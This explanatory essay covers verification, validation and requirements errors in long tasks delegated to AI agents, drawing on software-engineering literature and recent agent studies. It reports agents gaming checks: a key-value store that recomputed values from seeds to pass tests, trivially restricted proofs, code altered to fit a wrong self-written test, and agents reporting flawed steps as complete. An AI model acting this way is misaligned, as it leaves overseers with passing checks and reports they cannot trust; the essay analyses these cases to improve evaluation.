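# Verification, validation and requirements errors in long AI tasks

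## Verification, validation and the kinds of error in a delegated task

Verification means checking that a piece of work meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. Validation means checking that work which meets the specification also serves its users' needs in the conditions where they will use it. Engineers have long applied both to spacecraft and large software systems, which can meet their specifications and still be of little use to the people who ordered them.

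The distinction also applies to tasks delegated to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can edit files, run code and work unattended for hours. The specification for such a task is often little more than the prompt. A coding agent can write software, test it and fix failures until every visible check passes, as *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes in detail. A stakeholder, someone with the authority to decide whether the result is acceptable, then has to decide how much weight to give those checks.

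### Boehm's two questions and what the standards make of them

The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized verification as the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" He covered the subject in a 1979 conference paper, *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*, and again in a 1984 magazine article, *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, which later course material cites as the source of the two questions.

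The current IEEE standard, 1012-2024, retains both verification and validation. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body that publishes it, describes the two processes together as establishing whether what an activity produces conforms to that activity's requirements and suits its intended use and users' needs. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines them more concretely. Verification is proof that the product meets each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation is proof that it "accomplishes the intended purpose in the intended environment". For example, an engineer can verify the brightness of a cockpit display with a meter. To validate that pilots can read the controls in low light, NASA's *Product Validation* suggests having a pilot perform flight tasks in a mock-up under those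 conditions.

Verification generally gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas validation may need a value judgment about whether the result is good enough, according to Snoderly and Faisandier in *System Verification*, an article in a reference work for systems engineers. Pezzè and Young (2008) explain why in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*. A specification should be precise enough that nobody can disagree about whether a given behaviour is acceptable, but a comparison with people's actual needs leaves room for misunderstanding and dispute. They call a system "useful" if it meets its actual goals and "dependable" if it is consistent with its specification.

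Not everyone uses the words this way, and Boehm did not always either. In 1984 he formally defined verification as comparing each phase's products with the requirements from the previous phase, and validation as evaluating the finished software for "compliance with software requirements". UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) reproduces these definitions for students. Under these definitions, a product that matched a mistaken requirements document would pass validation. *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (Collofello, 1988) gave a similar definition and warned that the terminology was often confusing.

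Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a talk to systems engineers, found that official manuals still disagreed about the term. The US aviation regulator's manual limited validation to checking whether the requirements were correct and complete, while a US health department guide used it to mean that the product conforms with client requirements. Armstrong also asked students to name validation risks and ways to reduce them early. They mostly named technical risks of missing the specification and proposed more testing against it. Few proposed visiting the site or showing a prototype to the people who would operate the system. This is classroom experience, not a survey, but it fits Armstrong's suspicion that people tend to focus on the target they have in writing. NASA's sense of validation is the useful one for delegated work because it separates whether the work meets the need from whether it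 matches the document.

### The chain from what people want to what they get

A delegated task runs from what the stakeholders want to a written specification, the finished work, the check and then real use. *Verification and Validation in Context*, a diagram from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), puts verification and validation questions at each step of a similar chain. The questions continue after delivery, and one of the later ones is "Do we still have the right system?"

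In the 1990s, the requirements engineering researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out what has to hold along this chain for people to get what they wanted. They started from the idea that requirements are about the world, not the software. Zave later summed up their 1997 paper by saying that, when it comes to requirements, the environment "is the only thing". *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on that environment. A specification is a restricted kind of requirement that gives the builder enough to build from without knowing anything more about the environment.

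In the notation that Sion and April use, R is the requirement, S the specification, W the assumptions about the world in which the program will run, and P the program. The condition has two parts:

S ∧ W ⊨ R  and  P ⊨ S

The sign ∧ means "and", and ⊨ can be read as "guarantees". The specification S and the assumptions about the world W must together guarantee the requirement R, and the program P must satisfy S. If both conditions hold and W is true, running P brings about R. A test provides only evidence about whether P ⊨ S holds, and that evidence can be poor.

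A delegated task can go wrong in four places. Sion and April describe four gaps in similar terms, call the last one the "model gap", and explain what can close each.

| Kind of error | Where it lies | What it is | What can close it, according to Sion and April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements error | Between R and S | The specification omits, misstates or wrongly ranks what the stakeholders want | Not verification alone; a person has to approve what the checks must demonstrate |
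| Conformance error | Between S and P | The work fails to do what the specification says, including work based on a misreading of it | Verification |
| Evaluation gap | Between the check and S | The check accepts work that violates the specification, usually because it covers too little | Keeping some of the checks hidden from the agent |
| Environment gap | Between W and real use | The conditions assumed in checking differ from those met in use | Not verification alone; evidence from real use has to correct the assumptions |

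### One sales report, four ways to get it wrong

Suppose a sales manager wants to know how much money each region brought in last month, to decide where to send stock. That is R. The manager asks an agent for a script that runs on the first of each month and adds up the value of all orders in each region dated in the previous calendar month. That is S. The assumptions W include that every sale passes through the orders database and that every price in it is in pounds. The script is P. The only check is a test that the script's totals for April equal the totals the manager worked out by hand from the list of orders.

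**Requirements error.** A manager's prompt for a sales report leaves out refunds, so a region with heavy returns comes out as the best seller and the manager sends it more stock. The script follows the prompt exactly. Subtracting refunds was an unstated requirement, much as a software team expects new code to follow its coding standards. In their 1982 survey, *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*, Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky singled out such omissions as "particularly pernicious and difficult to discover". They also pointed out that good qualities conflict, so each project has to decide which come first. For example, if some shops enter their orders a day late, a sales report on the first of the month is prompt but incomplete. A manager who asks for the report that day, but would rather have waited two days for full figures, has ranked promptness and completeness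 wrongly in the prompt.

In a **conformance error**, the specification is correct but the work violates it. For example, a prompt specifies the previous calendar month, but the agent writes a script that takes the previous thirty days. Run on 1 June, the script covers 2 to 31 May and omits sales from 1 May. Run on 1 March, it includes one or two days of January. If the prompt had asked only for "the last month", both readings would have been possible, and the specification would be at fault for the same faulty report instead of the script.

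**Evaluation gap.** April has thirty days, so a script that takes the thirty days before 1 May covers April exactly and passes the manager's test. A test on May, which has thirty-one days, would have exposed the mistake if someone other than the agent had worked out the expected totals. If the agent had written the test from its own misreading, the script and the test would have agreed every month, even when both were wrong.

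Some incompleteness is unavoidable in testing. Pezzè and Young take a one-line program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which at a billion tests a second would take nearly six centuries to try (their own figure, 30,000 years, is too high). To measure how much a visible set of tests overstates correctness, Sion and April compare it with held-out tests, which are tests of the same specification that the agent never sees:

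evaluation gap = Pr(work passes the visible tests) − Pr(work passes the held-out tests)

If 95 of 100 scripts passed the visible tests and 70 passed the held-out tests, the gap would be 25 percentage points. Both sets of tests come from the same specification, so the refunds would still be missing even if the gap were zero.

A check can also be inadequate when the work is correct. In an experiment on three small software services, Sion and April planted 46 faults to see whose tests would catch them. The agent's original programs were correct, but its tests missed subtle interactions. A second agent that started without the first one's conversation caught more of the faults. Using a model from a different company for the second agent did not improve the results further. The second agent also found ambiguities in the specification, which helps somewhat with requirements errors, although a person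 still has to resolve the ambiguities. Occasionally it wrote tests that misstated what the specification required.

**Environment gap.** In July the firm opens a shop in Dublin, and the orders database starts to receive prices in euros, which the script adds up as if they were pounds. By now the agent has corrected the thirty-day mistake and the prompt covers refunds, so the script satisfies its specification and passes its tests, but one of the assumptions in W is no longer true. IEEE's *Software Verification and Validation* (2004), an earlier edition of the standard, places this concern under validation because solving "the right problem" includes using the proper system assumptions.

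The distinction between this case and the missing refunds is less clear than the table suggests. One could also attribute the missing refunds to a false assumption that nobody returns anything. A workable test is whether the manager would have objected on rereading the prompt the day it was written. The manager would have objected to the missing refunds, but nobody would have objected to the pounds, because the firm had no sales in euros then.

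### Outcome checks and the length of a task

The manager's April test is an outcome check, meaning a test, score or proof that someone applies to the finished result without reading how the agent made it. Outcome checks are easy to repeat, so they are the natural way to grade large numbers of agents, and much of what researchers know about agents on long tasks comes from them.

The best-known measure of how long a task is comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They estimated the times for 21 tasks. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs, regardless of how long the agent takes. It is calculated as the geometric mean of the successful human attempts, so attempts of one hour and four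 hours give a length of two hours. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, with the aim of making it thirty times faster, takes eight hours. METR counts a working month as 167 hours.

The people METR timed had about five years' relevant experience on average but no background in the particular task. On some changes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. An eight-hour task therefore takes a capable newcomer eight hours, but would perhaps take an insider less than two. Insiders are presumably faster partly because they know about requirements that nobody wrote down.

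From these lengths METR computes a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers fit a curve for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t the length of the task, h the model's horizon and β how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so a task with t equal to h has even odds. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. By late 2026 leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR scored every task automatically, so its horizons measure success at passing outcome checks on tasks already specified well enough for a program to grade.

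One view is that judgments about requirements and priorities take up a growing share of the work, and of the errors, as tasks lengthen from minutes to months, because more of a longer task consists of deciding what to build and what matters most. Another view is that failures to meet the specification grow just as fast with length, so the share need not rise. A third view is that the share matters less than it seems, because people can settle the requirements before the work begins or leave them to the agent.

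## Why passing every check cannot show that the specification was right

All three views rest on the premise that passing checks, no matter how many, cannot show that the specification was right. This follows from the way agents work through a task, and it holds however capable the agent is.

### What stays fixed while the agent works

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, describe that way of working as a loop. Before it starts, someone settles the specification S, the assumptions W about the conditions the program will meet, and a check, which can be called E. Often nobody writes W down, and it exists only in the choice of test data. The agent writes a first version of the program P and runs the check, which returns a pass or a fail, usually with error messages or a score. After a fail the agent revises P and runs the check again. The loop ends when

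E(P, S, W) = pass

Only P changes from one round to the next. R, what the stakeholders want, does not appear in the formula at all.

Suppose two sales managers give an agent the same prompt for a regional sales report and the same test on April's figures. One wants refunds subtracted, to decide where to send stock. The other wants sales before refunds, to work out commission. The agent has the same S, W and E in both cases, so it could go through the same rounds and deliver the same script, which passes the test but is right for only one manager. Nothing in the record of the loop distinguishes the two cases. Adding a thousand tests derived from the same prompt would not help, because the cases would still be identical. The same reasoning applies to W, since a firm that will always sell in pounds and a firm about to open a shop in Dublin can supply the same test data.

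Some faults in a specification show up inside the loop. If no program could satisfy the specification, the agent never passes every check, though it may be hard to tell an impossible task from a difficult one. A careful reader can also find contradictions and ambiguities in the text, as the second agent did in Sion and April's experiment. An agent may guess from its training that sales reports usually subtract refunds. That information is useful, but it comes from outside the loop and remains a guess until someone with authority confirms it.

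Repeated checking adds a further problem, because each error message and score gives the agent more information about what the check accepts, and the version kept is the one that best satisfies the check. Krentsel and colleagues call it reward hacking when a program scores better by violating what the stakeholders want and the check accepts it because of a flaw in S or W. This can happen without any deception by the agent. Extra reviewing agents can catch ordinary defects, but if they have only the same S, W and E, they judge the work on the same premises.

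### The key-value store that kept no values

A key-value store is a program that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, had coding agents write such stores from scratch, each for one pattern of use, and redesign them for speed over up to 50 rounds. They chose key-value stores partly because correctness is easy to check. A read must return exactly the bytes last written under that key, and they expected such a simple test to leave little room for false optimizations.

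In one early run the agent made no progress for about twelve rounds, and then the store became about six times faster. The test data came from YCSB, a standard benchmark for data stores, which computes each value from the key and a small seed. The agent's program had stopped storing the values and instead kept a 16-byte seed for each key, then recomputed the value on each read. The bytes matched, so the program passed the correctness checks.

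The program gained speed by avoiding slow reads from disk. An example specification in the paper has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and a memory budget of 8 GB, so an ordinary store would have to fetch much of its data from disk. The seeds for all 250 million keys would take up only 4 GB and fit in memory. But a program can't recompute a customer's address or a photograph from its key, so this one would have been useless for storing real data. None of the tests revealed this. A human reviewer, surprised by the jump in speed, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads.

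Krentsel and colleagues find two separate faults in this case. The specification omitted the requirement to keep whatever values clients supply, and the test data were predictable in a way that real data are not.

If someone added the missing requirement but left the benchmark alone, the program would violate its specification and still pass, because the test would compare the same predictable bytes. Filling the benchmark with random values instead would make the recomputing program fail, but the specification would still not require the store to keep the values. A store that held them in memory and lost them in a power cut could therefore pass. To address both problems, Liu and colleagues recommend hidden randomness in the values of each run, together with tests that restart the store or put its memory under pressure.

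It is debatable whether the requirement was missing. The example specification requires a read to return the "last Upsert", meaning the last value written. Taken strictly, that covers every possible value, so the recomputing program breaks the rule as soon as a client writes something unpredictable. On this reading, only the test data were at fault, and the case is purely an environment gap. But Krentsel and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the original experiment, maintain that few people would think to write down that a store must store things ("certainly we didn't!"). Any count of requirements errors depends on how such cases are classified.

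They also cite a case in which a missing requirement explains the whole failure. An optimizer had to spread work evenly among a language model's experts, which are components of the model, and it improved its balance score by sending some of them no work. More realistic data would not have helped, because the objective did not require every expert to receive work.

### Proof as the limiting case

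Tests cover a sample of cases, whereas a mathematical proof can cover all of them. For a fixed S and W, a sound proof that P satisfies S closes the evaluation gap. It does not rule out errors in S or W, and researchers have found faults in formally verified systems. Pure mathematics removes one more source of error, since a theorem has no conditions of use to misjudge. The remaining question is whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

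Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post from a project that introduces mathematicians to the language, illustrates the problem with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because in Lean the natural numbers ℕ include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no proof of it can pass.

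Failed proof attempts therefore tend to expose a misstatement that makes a theorem too strong, but not one that makes it too weak. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misstatement of the weaker kind from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. Karazoupis replaced exact equality with a difference of this kind, which made the pair 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six proof checkers in the experiment accepted the proof, although by ordinary arithmetic the pair was wrong for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers tested, all except 6. The experiment shows that such an error can pass the checkers, but because the error was planted, it does not show how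 often this happens.

The asymmetry also means that a pass can sometimes count in favour of a specification. The company Axiom's AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The statement of the theorem alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is correct. Presumably most slips in the definitions would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. Few software specifications are protected in this way. For example, a specification that mistakenly leaves refunds out of a sales report can still be met, and the script is easier to write.

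In practice, formal statements can differ from the informal ones they accompany. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of 290 theorems, or 13%, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary instead. The 13% is not an error rate, because OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, and some of it was probably unfinished. But the mismatches show that readers learn little from the words "checked in Lean" until someone has read the formal statement. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven specialists in formal proof, found that many of the paired informal and formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

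The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce new results, makes reading the formal statement part of verification. Anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". A Lean expert has to confirm that the statement matches the claim, unless the maintainers of Lean's main library have already checked it.

The value of a formal proof also depends on what it is for. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow does not follow the proof in the accompanying paper. An AI translating a written argument can change its meaning to get something that Lean accepts. Avigad and colleagues nevertheless see little doubt that the result is correct. These positions are compatible because the Lean proof is enough for a reader who wants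 to know whether the theorem is true, but not for a referee who wants to know whether the written argument works. Avigad and colleagues also describe a project on sphere packing whose members threw away a complete AI-generated formalization because cleaning it up was more trouble than starting again. They needed code that was not only correct but that other mathematicians could build on.

### Agents that write their own checks

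On many tasks the agent writes part of the check. If it also writes the formal specification, it can make the proof trivial. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, gave agents small programs and asked them to state and prove what the programs do. One program used a loop to add up numbers. In two attempts under different instructions, the agent proved a claim only for N ≤ 0, where there is nothing to add. The proofs were valid, but a separate check on the range of inputs rejected them. An agent can also cheat by adding a rule that asserts the desired result.

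Zhai and colleagues tested whether anything besides the proof checker could detect such defects. They assembled 12 pairs of packages. Each package contained a program, a specification and a proof, and one package in every pair had a planted defect. All 24 passed the proof checker, but an AI auditor that examined the specifications and the assumptions behind the proofs identified all 12 defective packages and accepted all 12 clean ones. With so few pairs, the true detection rate could be as low as 76%. The second reader can evidently be an AI, provided it has a description of the task to compare with the formal claim. A proof limited to easy inputs is an evaluation gap when compared with that description, but the same restriction becomes a requirements error if the formal claim is the only specification anyone keeps.

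Agents also write ordinary tests, and honest tests can fall short in a similar way. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave agents long programming tasks in which each step builds on the agent's earlier code and hidden tests grade the result. One task was to write a layout engine for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote an engine that passed every public test but got the size of floats wrong. A float is a box at one side of the page with text flowing around it. Two of the public tests covered the layout of floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

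If the agent had misread the CSS rules, any float tests it wrote would have repeated the misreading, as happened with the thirty-day mistake in the sales report. Zeng and colleagues found that agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a run on an email server, the Qwen 3.8 Max model wrote a test that put a command's arguments in the wrong order, then changed the working program to match the test, although a standards document in its workspace gave the correct order.

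These were conformance errors because the rules for floats and for the email command were available in writing, and hidden tests based on those rules could expose them. An agent's confidence provides little further evidence that its work is correct. Steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning any shortcomings failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

When some runs of a task passed and others failed, the main difference was what the agent compared its work with. In one task, moving an old application to newer software, two agents made an unnecessary upgrade that changed how the application handled two web requests. One agent compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference, reversed the upgrade and passed. The other agent did not make this comparison, and it failed.

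### Checks that can expose a wrong specification

The argument applies to checks derived from S and W. A check with a different origin can contradict the specification. For example, comparing the report with the money that reached each region's bank account would reveal the missing refunds. The sales manager could also ask a colleague who has never seen the prompt to describe what a report for planning stock should contain, then compare that description with the prompt.

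Sometimes running a program under realistic limits is enough to reveal a missing requirement. Liu and colleagues gave an agent a memory budget of 8 GB. The agent's first workable store used all 8 GB before handling any requests and crashed within 30 seconds. The people who wrote the specification had assumed that any reasonable program would leave some memory free. After they made this an explicit requirement, the same agent left about 15% free.

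For omissions that cause no crash, Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the first. The team releases the program to a small group of users, monitors it, and checks whether stakeholders reject anything it does. If they do, the team works out whether the fault is in P, S, W or E, revises that, and runs the inner loop again. This can expose errors in the specification, but successful use does not prove that the specification was right. Very small tasks don't need the second loop. If an 8-bit adder only has to produce the correct sum modulo 256, a person can state that requirement exactly and test all 65,536 pairs of inputs. If speed or power consumption also mattered, the second loop might be needed.

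Data from real use can also mislead when an agent optimizes against a fixed sample of it. Liu and colleagues tested one store on a recording of traffic from Meta, in which the keys happened to be closely packed whole numbers. The agent's program used each key directly as a position in a table, which was very fast but would have failed with text keys or with many new ones. The researchers' remedy is to scramble the keys in each run. They add that the store's owners should say so in the specification if they intend to use only closely packed whole numbers, which would make the shortcut a legitimate optimization.

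## The view that requirements take a growing share of long tasks

If no check can show that a specification was right, it matters how much of a task depends on the specification. On one view, that share grows with the task's length, because much of a long task consists of making decisions, while a short one leaves little to decide once someone has asked for it.

### From a ten-line function to a month of work

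*5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a blog post drawing on its author's experience at METR, discusses why AI models fall behind people as tasks get longer. Its first hypothesis is that longer tasks are less well defined and need judgment or taste, which models lack. A one-minute programming task might be a ten-line function or a simple database query, and a fifteen-minute one a small script or an easy bug fix. Both are easy to describe and score. An eight-hour task probably needs a good deal of design taste. A month-long task probably involves talking to a stakeholder, or writing code with qualities that are hard to score automatically, such as maintainability.

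If this view is right, METR's measure doesn't represent long tasks well, because few month-long tasks are specified well enough for a program to grade. A model could keep improving on that measure while nobody counted the requirements errors it made on ordinary month-long work. The post's author does think that taste matters more in METR's longer tasks than in its shorter ones, because the longer ones require sophisticated software or repeated improvements to an experiment.

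The post offers this as one of five competing hypotheses and gives no measurements to support it. "Taste" also covers more than requirements. For example, code that is hard to maintain points to a requirements error only if nobody wrote down that it should be maintainable. The post's clearest example of requirements work, talking to a stakeholder, appears only in month-long tasks.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, compares two of his projects in *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts). In 2005 he and two friends spent four months, or one person-year, on the first version of Writely, which later became Google Docs. They dealt with problems as they came up, could keep the whole system in their heads and didn't worry about the long-term consequences of their decisions. The second project, Scalyr, a system for searching the logs that large web applications produce, took ten years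 and roughly 100 person-years. Midway through, the company lost its largest customer and had trouble finding new ones. After months of discussion it decided that its real advantage was handling large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea, and it spent the next several years building on that advantage. Following the original plan more closely would not have helped, because the plan had its priorities wrong or the market had moved.

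Newman was arguing against forecasts that an AI able to carry out a one-month project could soon manage one of any size by applying the same skills repeatedly. Most of the argument is about skills, such as keeping track of details and noticing what isn't working, but part of it concerns requirements. Finishing one piece of a large project teaches the engineer something about the rest, and many such small lessons can eventually lead to a new approach. If so, nobody can settle all the requirements on the first day and hand out the pieces as separate short tasks.

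The comparison also counts against the view, at least for tasks of up to a few months. A person-year is about twelve of METR's working months, yet Newman says Writely needed little big-picture thinking. One likely reason is that its builders also decided what it should do. The same was true of the first spreadsheet, according to *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (Jones, 2011). Its inventor was solving their own problem, so there were no other users to consult. Writely and Scalyr may differ as much because of how many people had a say in the requirements as because of how long the work took.

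### How length could raise the share

For the share to rise, requirements errors have to grow faster than conformance errors as tasks lengthen. It is not enough that they grow.

The simplest reason to expect this is that a longer task leaves more choices open. A sales manager who wants a monthly report can describe it in a few lines, because the report depends mostly on a handful of decisions, such as whether to subtract refunds. A system that orders stock for every region might take a month to build, and someone has to decide how far ahead it should forecast, which region gets the last pallet and who can overrule it. If the manager asks for this system in a prompt no longer than the one for the report, the agent has to guess most of the answers.

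The agent also writes much more code for the larger system and so has more chances to make ordinary mistakes, which means requirements' share rises only if the specification falls behind the work. Capers Jones, who has collected data on software projects for decades, gives some reason to think it does. Jones measures software in function points instead of lines of code. Function points count what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces. Jones predicts 50 pages of written requirements for a program of 100 function points and 2,500 pages for a system of 10,000, which is half as much text per function point.

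Conflicts could grow even faster, because n wants form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might clash, so five wants give 10 pairs and ten give 45. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a specification that sets a strict limit on response time and requires every request to be encrypted, without ranking the two. An instruction such as "Prioritize VIP traffic" may also mean one thing to a networking team and another to the billing team. Jones finds that having one user sit with the developers works well up to about 1,000 function points. Larger systems usually have more than 1,000 users, and no single person knows how all the others will use the software. But most pairs of wants never clash, and the parts of a program also interact in pairs, so conformance errors may grow just as quickly.

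People also discover some of what they want only when they see a result. In another example from Krentsel and colleagues, a company may realise that large refunds need a person's approval only when its agent processes the first four-figure one. People can react to a ten-line function within minutes. If an agent works for a month and shows nothing until the end, they react only after a month of work in the wrong direction, although regular demonstrations would shorten the delay.

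Such discoveries may not be errors. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) estimated that software projects spent 40 to 50% of their effort on avoidable rework, and named hastily specified requirements as one of its two major sources. But Boehm and Basili made an exception for requirements that emerge from prototypes and from stakeholders learning together. They considered the resulting rework unavoidable and did not want anyone to discourage it by calling the changes defects. On their accounting, a long project could spend a growing share of its work on requirements without requirements errors becoming a growing share of its errors.

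Needs can also change during a project. *Variations in Software Development Practices* (Jones, 2003) found, in data on about 12,000 projects, that requirements for companies' in-house systems could change by more than 2% a month. These changes add up over a long project. Jones later predicted that requirements would grow by 4% in total during a project of 100 function points and by 27% during one of 10,000. The monthly rates are similar (2% and 1.5%), and nearly all the difference comes from the larger project lasting about eighteen months instead of two.

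The number of requirements that change during a task depends on calendar time, which for an AI agent can be very different from task length. If requirements change at 2% a month and an agent finishes in a day what would take a person a month, less than 0.1% of them change before it delivers. Fast agents therefore avoid most of this effect, unless they spend weeks waiting for people to answer questions or approve each stage.

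Finally, later work builds on early mistakes. Steve McConnell, author of the programming handbook *Code Complete*, describes this in *Less is More*, a 1997 article in the magazine *Software Development*. One sentence of requirements can lead to a handful of design diagrams, a few hundred lines of code, several dozen tests and many pages of instructions. If the sentence is wrong, all of these may have to change, whereas a one-minute task leaves hardly anything to redo. A longer task can therefore make each requirements error more work to fix, but this effect doesn't add to the number of errors. An early conformance error, such as a badly designed database, can spread in the same way.

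### What the records of human projects show

The most direct evidence for a growing share is a figure in McConnell's *Code Complete*. In O'Reilly's extract from the book, *Effect of Project Size on Errors*, the text accompanying the figure attributes a larger percentage of errors to requirements and design as projects grow. The caption cites work by Boehm (1981), Grady (1987) and Jones (1998), and includes the caveat that errors sometimes still come mainly from construction, McConnell's term for detailed design, coding and unit testing.

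McConnell's magazine article attributes about 75% of all errors on small projects and about 50% on typical larger ones to construction. Errors in requirements and architecture make up the difference. These figures come from a technical report that Jones wrote at IBM in January 1977.

Errors outside construction thus double, from about 25% to about 50% of the total, but the figures do not separate requirements from architecture. Architecture is the division of a program into parts and the way the parts fit together. A poor architecture often makes a program fail to meet a good specification, for example because it runs too slowly. McConnell's figures would be the same if requirements errors were 10% of the total at both sizes and architecture errors rose from 15% to 40%. Other sources also combine the two. *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It* (Berry, 2004) credits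 Boehm with tracing 65 to 75% of all errors to the requirements and design phases together.

The evidence on effort is similarly incomplete. McConnell presumes that large projects make more requirements and architecture errors because they spend proportionately more time on those activities. But he leaves requirements out of his chart of effort by project size because the time spent on them "isn't necessarily related to the time spent implementing them". That is a fair reason to omit them from a chart about building software, but it means the chart doesn't support his explanation for requirements errors.

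The chart shows construction's share of the effort shrinking from as much as 80% on a small project to no more than that of architecture, integration or system testing on a very large one. Verification therefore takes up much of the share that construction loses. Jones's data on 12,000 projects fit this pattern. The smallest projects involved 4 activities and the largest 23, and the additions included integration, several kinds of testing and quality assurance. Another extract from McConnell's book, O'Reilly's *Amount of Time to Spend on Upstream Prerequisites*, puts requirements, architecture and planning together at 10 to 20% of the effort on a well-run project. It says the right amount depends on the project's needs, but gives no trend with project size.

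Jones's more recent figures do count requirements errors separately. One set is in the 2011 paper, and the other is from a later book, *The Economics of Software Quality*, which Ganssle's *Requirements Defects* summarizes for engineers. Ganssle converts function points to lines of code at 100 lines per function point, and the table below converts them back to function points.

| | 100 function points | 10,000 function points |
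|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, according to Jones | 10 | 875 |
| The same, per function point | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Requirements errors, according to Ganssle | 75 | over 10,000 |
| The same, per function point | 0.75 | over 1 |
| Proportion of these that reach users, according to Ganssle | 11% | about 20% |
| Cost of requirements work per function point, according to Jones | $298 | $281 |

In the first set, requirements errors grow slightly more slowly than the size of the software. In the second, they grow faster than the software by a third or more. The two sets' error counts for the large system also differ by a factor of more than eleven.

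Neither set of figures shows that requirements errors make up a growing share of all errors. McConnell's article reports many times more errors of all kinds per function point on very large projects than on small ones. If requirements errors grow only about as fast as the software does, their share of the total falls. Requirements also become a smaller part of the work. Their cost per function point hardly changes in Jones's figures, while McConnell's article puts productivity on the largest projects at about a tenth of that on the smallest, so the rest of the work costs more per function point.

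All these numbers are rough. Jones's 2011 figures are predictions from an estimating tool he developed, and Ganssle passes on a warning that the data in the book vary enormously between projects. The predictions are also not entirely consistent about whether longer tasks leave more requirements open. Jones puts the written requirements at 95% complete for the small program and 60% for the large system. But the same table lists 65 written and 11 missing requirements for the small program, and 7,407 and 1,050 for the large system, which would make them 86% and 88% complete.

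In both sets of figures, requirements errors are harder to remove from large systems. The proportion that reaches users nearly doubles in Ganssle's summary, and the proportion removed before delivery falls from 96% to 84% in Jones's predictions. Tests written from the requirements do not help remove these errors. Jones notes that the two-digit years behind the Y2K problem remained through years of testing because they were an explicit requirement.

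There is also some evidence against giving requirements such prominence. In 2008, McConnell's company, Construx, surveyed software professionals about common project mistakes. When an aerospace reader asked why requirements had not come out on top, McConnell replied in *Why Requirements Weren't More Prominent in Construx's Classic Mistakes Survey* that the survey's options included five mistakes related to requirements. Only one, the steady addition of features, made the overall top ten, at number seven, and none made the top ten for severity. McConnell added that requirements problems are often symptoms of something else, such as a schedule too optimistic to leave time for them. However, the survey had no option called simply "bad requirements", and it asked for people's impressions.

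### The dispute over late fixes

A famous figure supports the idea that early mistakes become expensive. In 2001, Boehm and Basili wrote that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than doing so during requirements and design. They had added "often" to the earlier claim because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and because a good architecture could reduce it even for large ones by confining most fixes to small parts of the program.

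Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, traced the claim to its sources and tested it on new data. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related work. They found nine sources with evidence from real projects, but could not obtain the underlying data. One published table listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only one used real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples. In a small survey on eleven supposed laws of software engineering, practitioners still agreed most with the law that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production.

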